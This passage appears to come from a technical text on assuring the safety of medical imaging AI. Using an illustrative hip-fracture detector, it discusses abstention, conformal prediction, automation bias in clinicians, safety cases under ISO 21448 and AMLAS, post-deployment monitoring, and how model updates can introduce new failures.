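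*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested two chest X-ray models, both trained on data from one American hospital, at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The margin separated false alarms from correct alarms with an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.69. It separated missed findings from correct negative results better, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.84, which is encouraging for a device whose main hazard is a missed fracture. The study also tested heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the result. Adding a measure of whether the heat map focused on the chest produced no meaningful gain, and at the Hanoi hospitals it made error detection worse for one model.

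A model's confidence therefore seems more useful for finding doubtful results on familiar kinds of images than for finding unfamiliar images. Using it also requires a threshold, which may not transfer to a new hospital, as with the Adelaide hip model. At Stanford, one of the chest models detected fewer than 1% of cases of fluid in the lungs, down from 42% at the original hospital. If the makers of the hip software defined "uncertain" as close to a threshold that did not transfer, the software would withhold results on the wrong films.

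### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of plausible answers, and guarantees that the set will contain the right one in a chosen share of cases. This share is called coverage. For the hip software, the set could contain "fracture", "no fracture" or both, and the device would abstain when it contained both. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, set out the procedure:

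1. Collect n calibration images with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. For each image, calculate how badly the correct answer fits. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new image, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

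With 99 films and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. A film with a fracture probability of 0.4 gets both answers, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets only "no fracture".

If the new film comes from the same source as the 99 calibration films, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds however poor the model is, but it requires the new film and the calibration films to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

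The guarantee can protect rare patients poorly even when this condition holds, because it is an average over everyone. If 1 patient in 10 has a fracture, a program that always answered "no fracture" would reach 90% coverage. The makers can calibrate fractures separately, but 95% coverage of fractures could still consist of 97% in ordinary bone and 30% in deformed bone. In a test on skin images, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*) found that overall coverage met the target, but the sets included the right answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for harmless moles.

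When a device moves to a new hospital, even its average coverage may fall below the target. The table compares coverage on data like the calibration cases with coverage on other data in three studies, each with a target of 90%. These are Hasan and colleagues' study of diabetic eye disease, *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, and *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), which deals with chronic kidney disease.

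| Task | Coverage on similar data | Coverage on data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Grading diabetic eye disease (two models, four methods) | 90.5–95.8% | 65.7–85.8% |
| Sorting skin lesions | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Predicting kidney disease | 97% | 22–25% |

Coverage fell furthest short for severe eye disease, which made up about 5% of the training images but 18% of the outside collection. One model's coverage of severe disease in that collection was as low as 30%. Hasan and colleagues raised this to 71% by requiring each set to consist of neighbouring grades, such as moderate and severe. This increased the average set size from 1.4 grades to 1.9, so doctors would get less specific answers.

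Recalibrating on local cases can restore average coverage. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, recalibrating on 1,000 images from an outside collection gave 90.2% coverage on the rest of that collection. Statistical corrections are less dependable. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, coverage in another group of pancreatic cancer patients stayed near 85% against a target of 95%, even after a correction for the shift. Local recalibration would do little for the hip software's rare cases, because 1,000 local films would include only about one fracture in a patient with undiagnosed bone disease.

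Conformal prediction is also a poor basis for deciding when to abstain. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that with two possible answers, 90% coverage could mean that 80% of patients get a correct single answer, 10% get both answers and 10% get a wrong single answer. It could also mean that 90% get both answers and 10% get a wrong one, so that every definite answer is wrong. They recommend selective classification, which sets a confidence cut-off to directly control accuracy on the accepted cases.

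### Abstaining between two cut-offs

A device can use two cut-offs to decide when to withhold a result. It reports "no disease" for scores below the lower cut-off and "disease" for scores above the upper one, and passes the cases in between to a person. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, call their version SA-ROC, for safety-aware receiver operating characteristic. A hospital first sets the share of negative results and the share of positive results that must be correct. The method then tries every score in a set of diagnosed cases as a cut-off, and keeps those that meet these targets while letting the device decide as many cases as possible.

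The researchers applied the method to two FDA-cleared mammography systems, using 1,000 screening mammograms. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 400, and long-term follow-up had shown the other 600 to be benign. At the strictest setting, the device could not rule out any cancer.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.928 | 0.882 |
| Cases ruled out | 167 | 290 |
| Share of all 1,000 cases | 16.7% | 29.0% |
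| Share of the 600 benign cases | 28% | 48% |

The system with the lower AUC ruled out 123 more cases (95% confidence interval 87 to 150). System 1 was more efficient with targets below 95%. Radiologists had often marked the ruled-out cases as suspicious, so the method might also spare some women unnecessary further tests.

The reversal is possible because the AUC averages over all pairs of patients, whereas the strictest lower cut-off depends on the cancer with the lowest score. Suppose 399 of 400 cancers score higher than every benign case and the last one scores lower than all of them. The AUC is 0.9975, but the system can't safely rule out anyone.

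The result is also fragile because it depends on one case. Kim and colleagues set the cut-offs using the same 1,000 cases in which they counted the misses, so the count was zero by construction and is not evidence of safety. A new cancer has a 1 in 401 chance of scoring lower than all 400 in the study. In another 1,000 cases with the same mix, System 2 would therefore miss about one cancer while ruling out about 290 cases. The 95% upper limit is about 3 missed cancers, or 1% of the cases ruled out. For System 1, the limit is 1.8%. Reusing the cases doesn't raise the limit here, because a test of 290 cases with no misses and a cut-off fixed in advance would also give a limit of about 1%.

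The miss rate among the women ruled out also depends on the proportion of women with cancer, which was 40% in the study but is well below 1% in ordinary screening. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 women have cancer and that scores are distributed as in the study. System 2 would rule out about 48,000 women and miss about one cancer, with an upper limit of about four. The miss rate among the women ruled out would be far below 1%, although the share of cancers missed would be the same as in the study.

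The confidence interval for the difference between the systems is probably too narrow, because the researchers calculated it by resampling their 1,000 cases, and no resample can contain a cancer with a score below the lowest observed. They acknowledge that cut-offs based on so few extreme scores may be unstable and call for large studies at several hospitals. A hospital that adopts the method should choose its cut-offs on one set of cases and count the misses on another.

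### The trade-off for the hip software

In the illustration, the hip software examines 100,000 patients, of whom 10,000 have a fracture, and wrongly clears 500 of them. The makers add a band of scores just below the fracture threshold in which the software withholds a result and flags the case for urgent reading by a radiologist. Suppose the radiologist finds 9 in 10 of the fractures in the band, although the real figure would depend on how well people take over from the software.

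| Patients without a result | Fractures in the band | Misses avoided | Urgent readings for each further miss avoided | Urgent readings a year at a hospital with 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (2%) | 150 | 135 | 15 | 100 |
| 5,000 (5%) | 250 | 225 | 33 | 250 |
| 15,000 (15%) | 350 | 315 | 111 | 750 |
| 30,000 (30%) | 400 | 360 | 333 | 1,500 |

The fourth column shows how many urgent readings each one-step widening of the band adds per additional miss avoided. Going from 5% to 15% avoids 90 more misses but adds 10,000 urgent readings, or 111 for each miss avoided. Radiologists would have reported most of these films within a day anyway, so the main change is that they must read them sooner. At one hospital, staff could probably manage the five or so urgent readings a week from a 5% band, but a 15% band would add up to about two a day, and other patients' scans would have to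 wait.

The band helps least where the model is confidently wrong. Of the 500 missed fractures, 150 are in deformed bone. Suppose the model scores most of these so low that the 5% band includes only 30 of them. The makers could add an out-of-distribution detector that rejects 5% of ordinary films. It would catch about 61 of the remaining 120 fractures if it performed as ViM did on average in Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark, but only about 10 if it performed like softmax. Either detector could add up to 5,000 urgent readings, or about 80 for each fracture caught with ViM and 500 with softmax. None of the benchmark's images were hip films, so the makers would have to collect films of diseased hips and test the detector on them before deciding whether it is worth the extra work.

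Abstention can also fail suddenly when equipment changes. The skin-lesion system gave a definite result for 32% of cases on familiar equipment but only 11.5% on images from other devices, and the accuracy of those results fell from 97.9% to 93.0%. If a new X-ray machine tripled the hip software's abstention rate, radiologists would have three times as many urgent films to read, even if the software could read most of them correctly. The makers should therefore treat a surge of abstentions as a hazard in itself and agree with each hospital on an abstention rate at which staff switch the software off and return to their usual way of working.

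## When the clinician is the safeguard

Withholding doubtful results protects only patients whose films the software scores as doubtful. In the hip illustration, 120 of the 150 missed fractures in deformed bone score too low to count as doubtful, so the software reports "no fracture". Those patients depend on a doctor to look at the film and disagree with the software.

### Direct and indirect misuse

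Direct misuse, such as switching on a motorway function in a city, can make a system behave dangerously. Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep while supervising a car, doesn't change the system's behaviour but makes harm more likely or more severe. ISO also counts a passenger unbuckling a seat belt as indirect misuse, because a crash would then do more damage. It notes that misuse can result from overconfidence in a system.

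Running the adult hip software on a child is direct misuse because the software may mistake normal growth plates for fractures. Even a model built for children made this mistake in *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*. Accepting a "no fracture" result without looking at the film corresponds to a driver falling asleep at the wheel.

Over-reliance falls under SOTIF because the harm requires both a wrong output and a clinician who doesn't catch it. In the hospital, the two functional insufficiencies could be the model's weakness on deformed bone and a screen that lets a doctor accept a result without opening the image. The manufacturer can fix the screen, but no software can detect whether a doctor who opened the image studied it.

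A doctor may also study the film carefully and still change a correct opinion because of the software's answer. That is hard to call misuse, since the doctor is using the device as its maker intended. ISO separately lists poor design of the human-machine interface as a cause of hazardous events, so the hip team can't dismiss this as user error.

### The intensive-care simulation

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors stop dangerous advice. They put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a patient chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis. For each one, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen, and could then revise the doses, ask for senior help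 or say that the recommendation should be stopped.

The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Four of the six were safe, and two involved extreme under- or overdosing.

| | Safe advice (152 trials) | Unsafe advice (76 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for senior help after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
| Average number of times the doctor's gaze rested on the AI screen | 700 | 960 |

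Doctors stopped or sought senior help with 92% of the unsafe recommendations, leaving about six of 76 unquestioned. Counting requests for help as successes assumes that the senior doctor would have stopped the treatment, but senior participants failed to stop some unsafe recommendations themselves.

The option to ask for help seems to have been useful, particularly for junior doctors, who asked in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. The screen's explanations did not obviously help. The 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data looked no more at the explanations, the monitor or the chart when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In one unsafe scenario per doctor, the nurse tried to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe advice.

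The 83% is probably higher than a hospital could expect from the hip software's users. The doctors had no time pressure, saw unsafe advice in a third of cases, and knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. They also had a visible warning sign when a dose was extreme, while a wrong "no fracture" result looks the same as a correct one.

### Guidelines for the clinician's screen

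Hagiwara and colleagues turned the unsafe control actions from their STPA of diagnostic software into six design guidelines:

- Explain results clearly and in clinically relevant terms.
- Show the system's status and its confidence.
- Let clinicians ask for further explanation.
- Encourage them to verify results, without making them distrust the system altogether.
- Show where different explanations disagree.
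- Keep the mental load low.

They built a prototype screen that shows a confidence score, an agreement score for the explanations and a summary written by a language model. They validated the agreement score on the 40 skin images described earlier, where the heat maps seldom overlapped. Explanations based on recognisable skin features agreed better, with an average similarity of 0.70 out of 1, but agreement varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of almost 0.4.

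This validation shows that explanations often conflict, but the researchers didn't test whether conflict predicts a wrong diagnosis, and they didn't test the screen on clinicians. They acknowledge that two methods can make the same mistake, that clinicians may trust the summary without checking it, and that extra scores add to the mental load. The intensive-care doctors showed no extra interest in explanations, which is another reason for doubt. The guidelines give the hip team a useful list of problems to consider, but little evidence about which remedies work.

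### Automation bias in image reading

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

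The closest evidence for the hip software concerns disease that a system wrongly reports as absent. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists chest X-rays with and without invented AI results. For four X-rays with lung cancer that the invented results labeled normal, the radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in 2.7% of readings without AI and in 21% to 33% with it. Only five radiologists contributed to the analysis, so each percentage comes from about 20 readings.

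False alarms can sway readers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI product. Where the software marked an aneurysm that didn't exist, the three least experienced readers rated the vessel as certainly clear in 23% of readings with the software, down from 63% without it. The three most experienced readers did so in 63% of readings either way. The software also helped the least experienced readers, who found all the real aneurysms with it and 69% without it. The test included no aneurysm that the software had missed, but many readers said they trusted that its makers had tuned it to miss very little, which would make them less likely to look for a miss.

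A doctor can also reach the right diagnosis but still act on a wrong AI output. In a breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that trainees who had correctly categorised a case still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time. With the hip software, a doctor might similarly suspect a fracture but send the patient home because the screen shows "no fracture".

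### Whether a clinician makes rare failures tolerable

Manufacturers often argue that a rare error is acceptable because a clinician makes the final decision. The clinician does have information the software lacks. An emergency doctor can see that a patient can't stand, may know that the patient has Paget's disease, and can order a CT scan whatever the software reports.

Some evidence from unusual patients supports the argument. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a commercial product on children with brittle-bone disease. The software correctly cleared 57% of the examinations without a fracture, compared with a published figure of 92.5% in adults. Radiologists did better than the software, and they improved further when they used it.

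Routine practice also offers some support. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, studied a hospital where radiologists could choose whether to consult fracture software. The software missed 37 of 567 fractures, and the radiologists reported all 37. But they may have read many of these films without consulting the software, in which case its errors could not have misled them. They also missed 57 fractures that the software had detected.

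The main argument against relying on the clinician is that people are poor at watching for rare errors. In the illustration, the software misses a fracture in undiagnosed diseased bone once in 2,500 examinations. A doctor who uses it for 500 patients a year would encounter such a miss about once every five years, after hundreds of results that gave no reason for doubt. Frequent errors are easier to notice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 94 radiographers and students received feedback from a model that was right on 12 of 21 X-ray examinations, and their trust in it fell during the study.

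Clinicians can miss even a severe decline in an AI system's accuracy if it performs well at first. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds with AI advice. The advice was 90% correct in the first ten trials, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the following sets of ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly. The last ten trials also paired each sound with the wrong picture, so bad advice may not fully explain the final drop in participants' accuracy.

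Deferring to the software can be reasonable, which makes the habit hard to train away. On 197 subtle hip fractures in *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, the AI missed two and radiologists missed 15. A doctor who knows such figures has good reason to trust the software on a difficult film, but deformed bone is difficult for the software too. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, the protocol for a British trial, also notes that resident doctors and nurse practitioners, rather than radiologists, often make the first assessment in busy emergency departments.

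The effect on harm depends on the catch rate, the share of the software's misses that staff correct in time. The earlier estimate for undiagnosed bone disease assumed 50%. Bernstein and colleagues cite an older mammography study in which readers recognised 46% of certain cancers without computer assistance, but only 21% when the computer had failed to mark them, so a fall from 50% to 20% is plausible for the hip software. The table shows the effect among 100,000 patients, 100 of whom have a fracture in undiagnosed diseased bone. As before, one in five uncaught misses leads to serious harm.

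| Illustrative case | Missed by software | Caught by staff | Uncaught | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 50% caught | 40 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Staff rely on the software, 20% caught | 40 | 8 | 32 | 6.4 |
| Better model, 20% caught | 30 | 6 | 24 | 4.8 |

The lower catch rate raises harm by 60% and takes it above the makers' limit of 5 per 100,000. In the last row, the makers have reduced the model's misses by a quarter, which a team that tested only the model would report as an improvement. Harm is still higher than in the original estimate because staff check less.

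The device could still be better than no device. Suppose staff without software would find 50 of the 100 fractures. With the original model, they catch 20% of the 40 fractures it misses, which is eight. To do as well as they would without software, they would have to act on at least 42 of the 60 it flags. Whether a human makes rare failures tolerable therefore depends on how staff respond to both wrong and correct results, and the makers have to measure both.

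### What a designer can change and test

One common proposal is to make the doctor commit to an answer before the software shows its result. Schlicker and colleagues assigned half their participants to classify each heart sound before seeing the AI's advice, but this didn't improve their final accuracy. When the AI was always wrong, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The makers of the hip software shouldn't rely on this order as a safeguard, but recording the doctor's first answer lets the hospital send cases where it differs from the software's to a second reader. That check wouldn't depend on the first doctor's willingness to overrule the software, although it would add to the radiologists' work.

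Other details of the display may matter. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists missed 21% of the cancers that the AI called normal when it drew boxes around suspicious areas on other films, and 33% when it did not. The session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain some of the difference. Radiologists also followed false alarms slightly less often when they believed that the hospital would delete the AI result, but deleting results would make errors harder to investigate.

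The makers should also state the software's limits as error rates rather than accuracy rates. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students to classify invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Students who read that it was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than those who read that it was correct 80% of the time. The hip software could therefore display a warning that it misses 1 in 20 fractures, and more in deformed bone. In another of their experiments, people who had read a warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without the AI, so a warning is only a partial remedy.

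Training can cover the triggers the team already knows. Doctors could practise on films of diseased bone, or of fractures whose broken pieces line up in a smooth curve, shown with the software's wrong answer. A demonstration that shows only successes may make doctors less ready to catch such errors. Kim and colleagues used five correct examples to build their readers' trust before the test. Festor and colleagues suggest that a short briefing on a system's benefits and limits might have protected the doctors who gave in to the nurse, but they did not test one.

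To find out whether any of these measures work, the makers need a usability test in which a few of the AI results are deliberately wrong. Doctors like those who will use the software read archived films with known diagnoses. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, which shows how often clinicians change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI result. The hip team should also record whether the doctor would send the patient home. A comparison group should read the same films without the software, because doctors who expect its help may give a different first answer than they would without it.

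In the illustration, staff have to catch at least 37.5% of the misses in diseased bone to keep harm within the makers' limit. If 20 doctors each see four such misses and together catch 40 of the 80, the 95% lower limit on the catch rate is about 40%, just above the required rate. If they each see only two and together catch 20 of the 40, the lower limit is about 36%, and the test fails. These limits treat every reading as independent, but one doctor's answers tend to be similar, so the team should recruit more than 20 doctors and vary the films among them.

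Four errors in a session of 100 films is also a much higher rate than doctors would meet in practice, where the software wrongly clears about 1 patient in 200. Frequent errors may keep them unusually alert. The team could give a second group the same four errors spread over 800 films and several weeks. If that group catches fewer, its detection rate is the better one for the risk estimate.

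## Deciding on release and watching the device in use

The last two clauses of ISO 21448 cover the decision to release a system and the duty to keep checking it afterwards. The release decision depends on the results of all the earlier work.

A reviewer of the hip software would therefore need more than its detection rate. The file should contain the operating conditions with every entry decided, the hazard table with a limit for each row, the test results for known triggers, the evidence about unknown triggers, and the monitoring plan. It should also include the failed tests, because a device that passed on its tenth attempt may have passed by chance.

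### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case organises this material. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out that writing a safety case forces a team to state assumptions it might otherwise leave unspoken.

Suppose the makers claim that the hip software gives a result for the wrong hip in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. Their evidence is a test of 30,000 cases without such a result. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that the cases were independent, they came from hospitals like those that will buy the software, and the reviewers would have noticed a wrong-hip result. If any of these assumptions proves false, the same test results may no longer support the claim.

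Burton expresses the central claim about a model as a contract in which the output must meet a set of guarantees whenever the input meets a set of assumptions. For the hip software, the assumptions might include that the film is a complete frontal view of an adult. Nobody can check the contract for every possible film, so the makers have to infer that it holds from several kinds of evidence, such as measured failure rates, studies of the model's particular weaknesses, and tests of the safeguards that catch its errors. Burton expects that failure rates alone will usually not be enough. He adds that for many applications, developers may find no convincing argument until they narrow what the system is supposed to do.

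### AMLAS, stage by stage

The Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), the method behind the AI Clinician study, gives developers a template for such an argument. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York published it in 2021. It starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and has six stages:

1. Scoping. The team decides which system requirements depend on the model. For the hip software, missed fractures do, whereas a result attached to the wrong patient depends mostly on the hospital's computer systems.
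2. Safety requirements. The team turns its concerns into requirements that testers can check, such as a maximum miss rate in deformed bone.
3. Data management. The team specifies what makes its data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Model learning. Engineers train candidate models, compare them on the internal test data and record why they chose one.
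5. Model verification. Testers check the chosen model on data that had no influence on its training. For some properties, they can use a mathematical proof instead.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model in the full system and check that the system still meets its safety requirements under the specified operating conditions.

Each stage ends with a section of the argument, usually drawn as a diagram that connects claims, context and evidence. A team can return to any stage when a later one exposes a problem. The full process produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

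### Two early trials of the method

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers combined AMLAS with SOTIF in SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a trained model uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. The researchers followed the SOTIF loop for the car's hazards and AMLAS for the model, then published the software and its complete safety case.

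The work shows how specific such evidence has to be. To justify the balance of the training data, the researchers compared their simulated pedestrians with Swedish accident records. Women made up 31% of the adults and children killed, and the team raised their share of the data to 37.5% to reduce the risk of gender bias. The safety case was large even though it covered only very restricted driving conditions.

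SMIRK shows that a small team can complete the process, but it isn't evidence that the process makes real cars safer. The researchers warn that simulation makes the examples of non-pedestrians less convincing. Their test objects were simple shapes such as cones and pyramids, while objects on real streets are far more varied.

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022), published in the same year, examined whether AMLAS suits healthcare. The lead researcher worked at NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body in England. The team held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One made software that acts as a second reader of mammograms, and the other made software that predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care.

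Both companies thought they could follow AMLAS, and both already did much of what it requires. The main difference from AMLAS was that they inferred safety from performance figures without first working out what the wider clinical system required of the model. Laher and colleagues warn that an overall figure can hide problems in particular types of patient.

Laher and colleagues also found gaps in AMLAS itself. It has no stage after deployment, no defined place for changes in the data over time, and no explicit role for the hospital in deployment. They nevertheless conclude that it is suitable for healthcare if someone writes supplementary guidance. That is a reasonable reading of the workshops, but two companies are a very small sample, and the review's authors included staff of both and a researcher from York, where AMLAS originated.

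Later documents have filled some of these gaps. ISO/PAS 8800 made the safety case central to AI in cars in 2024. For medicine, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) has sections on operation, real-world performance and retiring a device, but it is a draft, and even the final version would be neither regulation nor guidance. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose five control points between a weakness in a model and harm to a patient, each with signals to watch and someone accountable for them. Nobody has tested their scheme prospectively. They also cite a review that found 77 governance frameworks for healthcare AI, many of them hard to apply. Despite the number of frameworks, there seems to be little evidence that any of them prevents harm.

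### The top of the argument for the hip software

The makers' main claim might be that the hip software poses no unreasonable risk when hospitals use it within its operating conditions. Five other claims would support it. The figures are the illustrative ones used so far.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The operating conditions and hazards are described well enough | Table of operating conditions; hazard analysis; search for new triggers | No list of hazards is provably complete |
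| Known triggers stay within their limits | Estimate of 4 serious harms per 100,000 patients from undiagnosed bone disease, against a limit of 5 | Few films of the disease |
| Failures from unknown triggers are rare enough | 30,000 cases without a wrong-hip result; estimate of failures on new types of case | New hospitals may differ from those in the test |
| Staff catch enough of the software's misses (weakest link) | Usability test in which doctors caught 40 of 80 misses in deformed bone | Doctors may catch fewer in daily work |
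| The risk will stay acceptable in use | Monitoring plan with rules for suspending the device | Nobody has yet used the plan |

The fourth claim is the weakest because a small error in it would defeat the main claim. Staff have to catch at least 37.5% of the misses, and the test's lower limit was only about 40%. If staff caught only 40%, the estimate for undiagnosed bone disease would rise from 4 serious harms per 100,000 patients to 4.8. If the software also missed half of these fractures instead of 40%, the estimate would be 6, which is over the limit for serious harm even though each claim can look acceptable on its own.

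More tests of the model wouldn't repair this link. Habli and colleagues point out that when a clinician makes the final decision, nobody can assure the software in isolation, because the clinician is part of the system. They also describe an awkward choice for clinicians, who gain little from the software if they form their own opinion every time, but no longer act as a safeguard if they accept its advice blindly.

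A cautious reviewer could recommend release only to departments where a radiologist reports the film before the patient goes home. That would add a check that doesn't rely on the emergency doctor. The makers could then measure the catch rate in real use before selling the software more widely.

### What to record, and which signals matter

A safety case written before release also goes out of date. Habli and colleagues argue that AI systems change the clinical environment they enter, which can invalidate its assumptions. They want developers to update the safety case with data from actual practice, and Clause 13 of ISO 21448 serves a similar purpose.

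The log has to include what happened as well as what the software reported. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that an incident report record the software version, the clinical setting, the state of the input, the output and its uncertainty, the user's response, what was done next, and how serious the result was. For the hip software, the makers would add the scanner model, the doctor's first opinion and the radiologist's final report. They should also keep a short record of every examination, including those that went well, because calculating a failure rate requires the total number of uses.

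| Signal | What it may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors override the software more often | A new trigger | A fall in overrides may mean that doctors have stopped checking |
| The software abstains more often | Unfamiliar patients or equipment | The software may still read most of the films correctly |
| Final reports disagree with the software | Missed fractures or false alarms | Fractures that the radiologist also missed stay hidden |
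| The mix of patients, scanners or images changes | The device is leaving the conditions its makers tested | Many changes do no harm |
| Patients return with a broken hip | A fracture that everyone missed | Some patients go to another hospital |

A change in the patients can make a device much less reliable within weeks. Alerts from one sepsis model more than doubled after the first COVID-19 patients entered hospital, even though no one had changed the software. The alerts increased because the model had trouble distinguishing COVID-19 from bacterial sepsis.

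The makers also need to decide how large a change should set off an alarm. In the illustration, the software wrongly clears 1 in 200 patients, so a hospital with 5,000 hip patients a year would see about two such errors a month. Suppose six or more errors in a month set off an alarm and an investigation. If errors occur independently, chance alone would set off the alarm about once every four years at one hospital, or about five times a year across twenty hospitals. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would go off after about four months on average. A lower threshold would detect the increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

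Monitoring rare triggers requires data pooled from many hospitals. If the device's misses in undiagnosed diseased bone doubled, staff at one hospital could hardly notice, but the rise would be clear in data from twenty, provided their radiologists record the bone disease in a way the makers can search.

### Who decides, and when to stop

Hospitals have the final reports and manufacturers have the model, so neither can do this work alone. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, to name one person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. That person needs help from clinicians, medical physicists and digital safety staff. For the hip software, it would be sensible for each hospital to be able to switch it off locally without asking the manufacturer, and for the manufacturer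 to decide on changes that affect every customer.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend setting the thresholds for action in advance, according to the local use of the device. The hip makers and their customers might agree on these rules:

- After any wrong-hip result, the hospital saves the film and log, and the makers investigate at once.
- If the makers confirm a trigger that staff can recognise, such as a particular splint, they tell all hospitals not to use the software on those patients until they have fixed it.
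- If harm exceeds its limit, or staff can't recognise the patients at risk, the makers suspend the device.
- If no change brings the risk back within its limit, they withdraw it.

Switching the device off can also hurt patients. In an earlier illustration, the software prevented 200 missed fractures and caused 50, so switching it off would increase missed fractures overall. IMDRF lists loss of clinical knowledge through over-reliance among the risks of AI devices, and staff who had lost practice might do worse than before the software arrived. The hospital therefore needs a plan for extra readings before it turns the device off.

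### When a repair causes a new failure

Most problems lead to an update, and an update can make the device worse for other patients. The SMIRK researchers measured a similar effect when they added a filter that rejects images unlike the training data. They needed the filter because the model alone mistook too many objects for pedestrians. The table gives results for 158,066 verification images at distances of up to 80 metres.

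| | Model alone | Model with filter |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The filter cut false detections from 0.21% of images to 0.015%, below the 0.1% limit, but it also rejected 2,762 images in which the model had correctly found a pedestrian. The researchers' figures imply that all of these pedestrians were within 50 metres, where the car has less time to stop. The system still met its 7% limit for misses at that distance. Missed pedestrians rose fourteenfold, but a reviewer who looked only at passes and failures would see a successful repair.

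On the internal test images, the filter had added only 20 misses. The verification images included children, whom the team had left out of the earlier set. The comparison shows why a team should judge a repair on data it didn't use to design the repair.

The same could happen to the hip software. Suppose the makers retrain it on diseased bone, and it now misses 90 of the 300 fractures there instead of 150. In other patients, its miss rate rises from 3.6% to 4.4%, or from 350 to about 427 of 9,700 fractures. The update improves detection in diseased bone, as intended, but the software misses about 17 more fractures in total.

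The makers can easily overlook a small rise like this if they compare only the overall rates. They should run both versions on the same films and examine every result that changed. On 2,000 ordinary fractures, the old version might miss 72 and the new one 88. The 16 additional misses could be the net result of the new version missing 46 fractures that the old one detected and detecting 30 that the old one missed. A radiologist can then look for a common feature in the 46.

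Pre-approved change plans make such checks part of regulation. In its guidance, FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The hip makers could commit to testing each retrained version on every patient group in the safety case and set a maximum permitted drop in performance for each group. If a version failed in any group, they could not release it under the plan.

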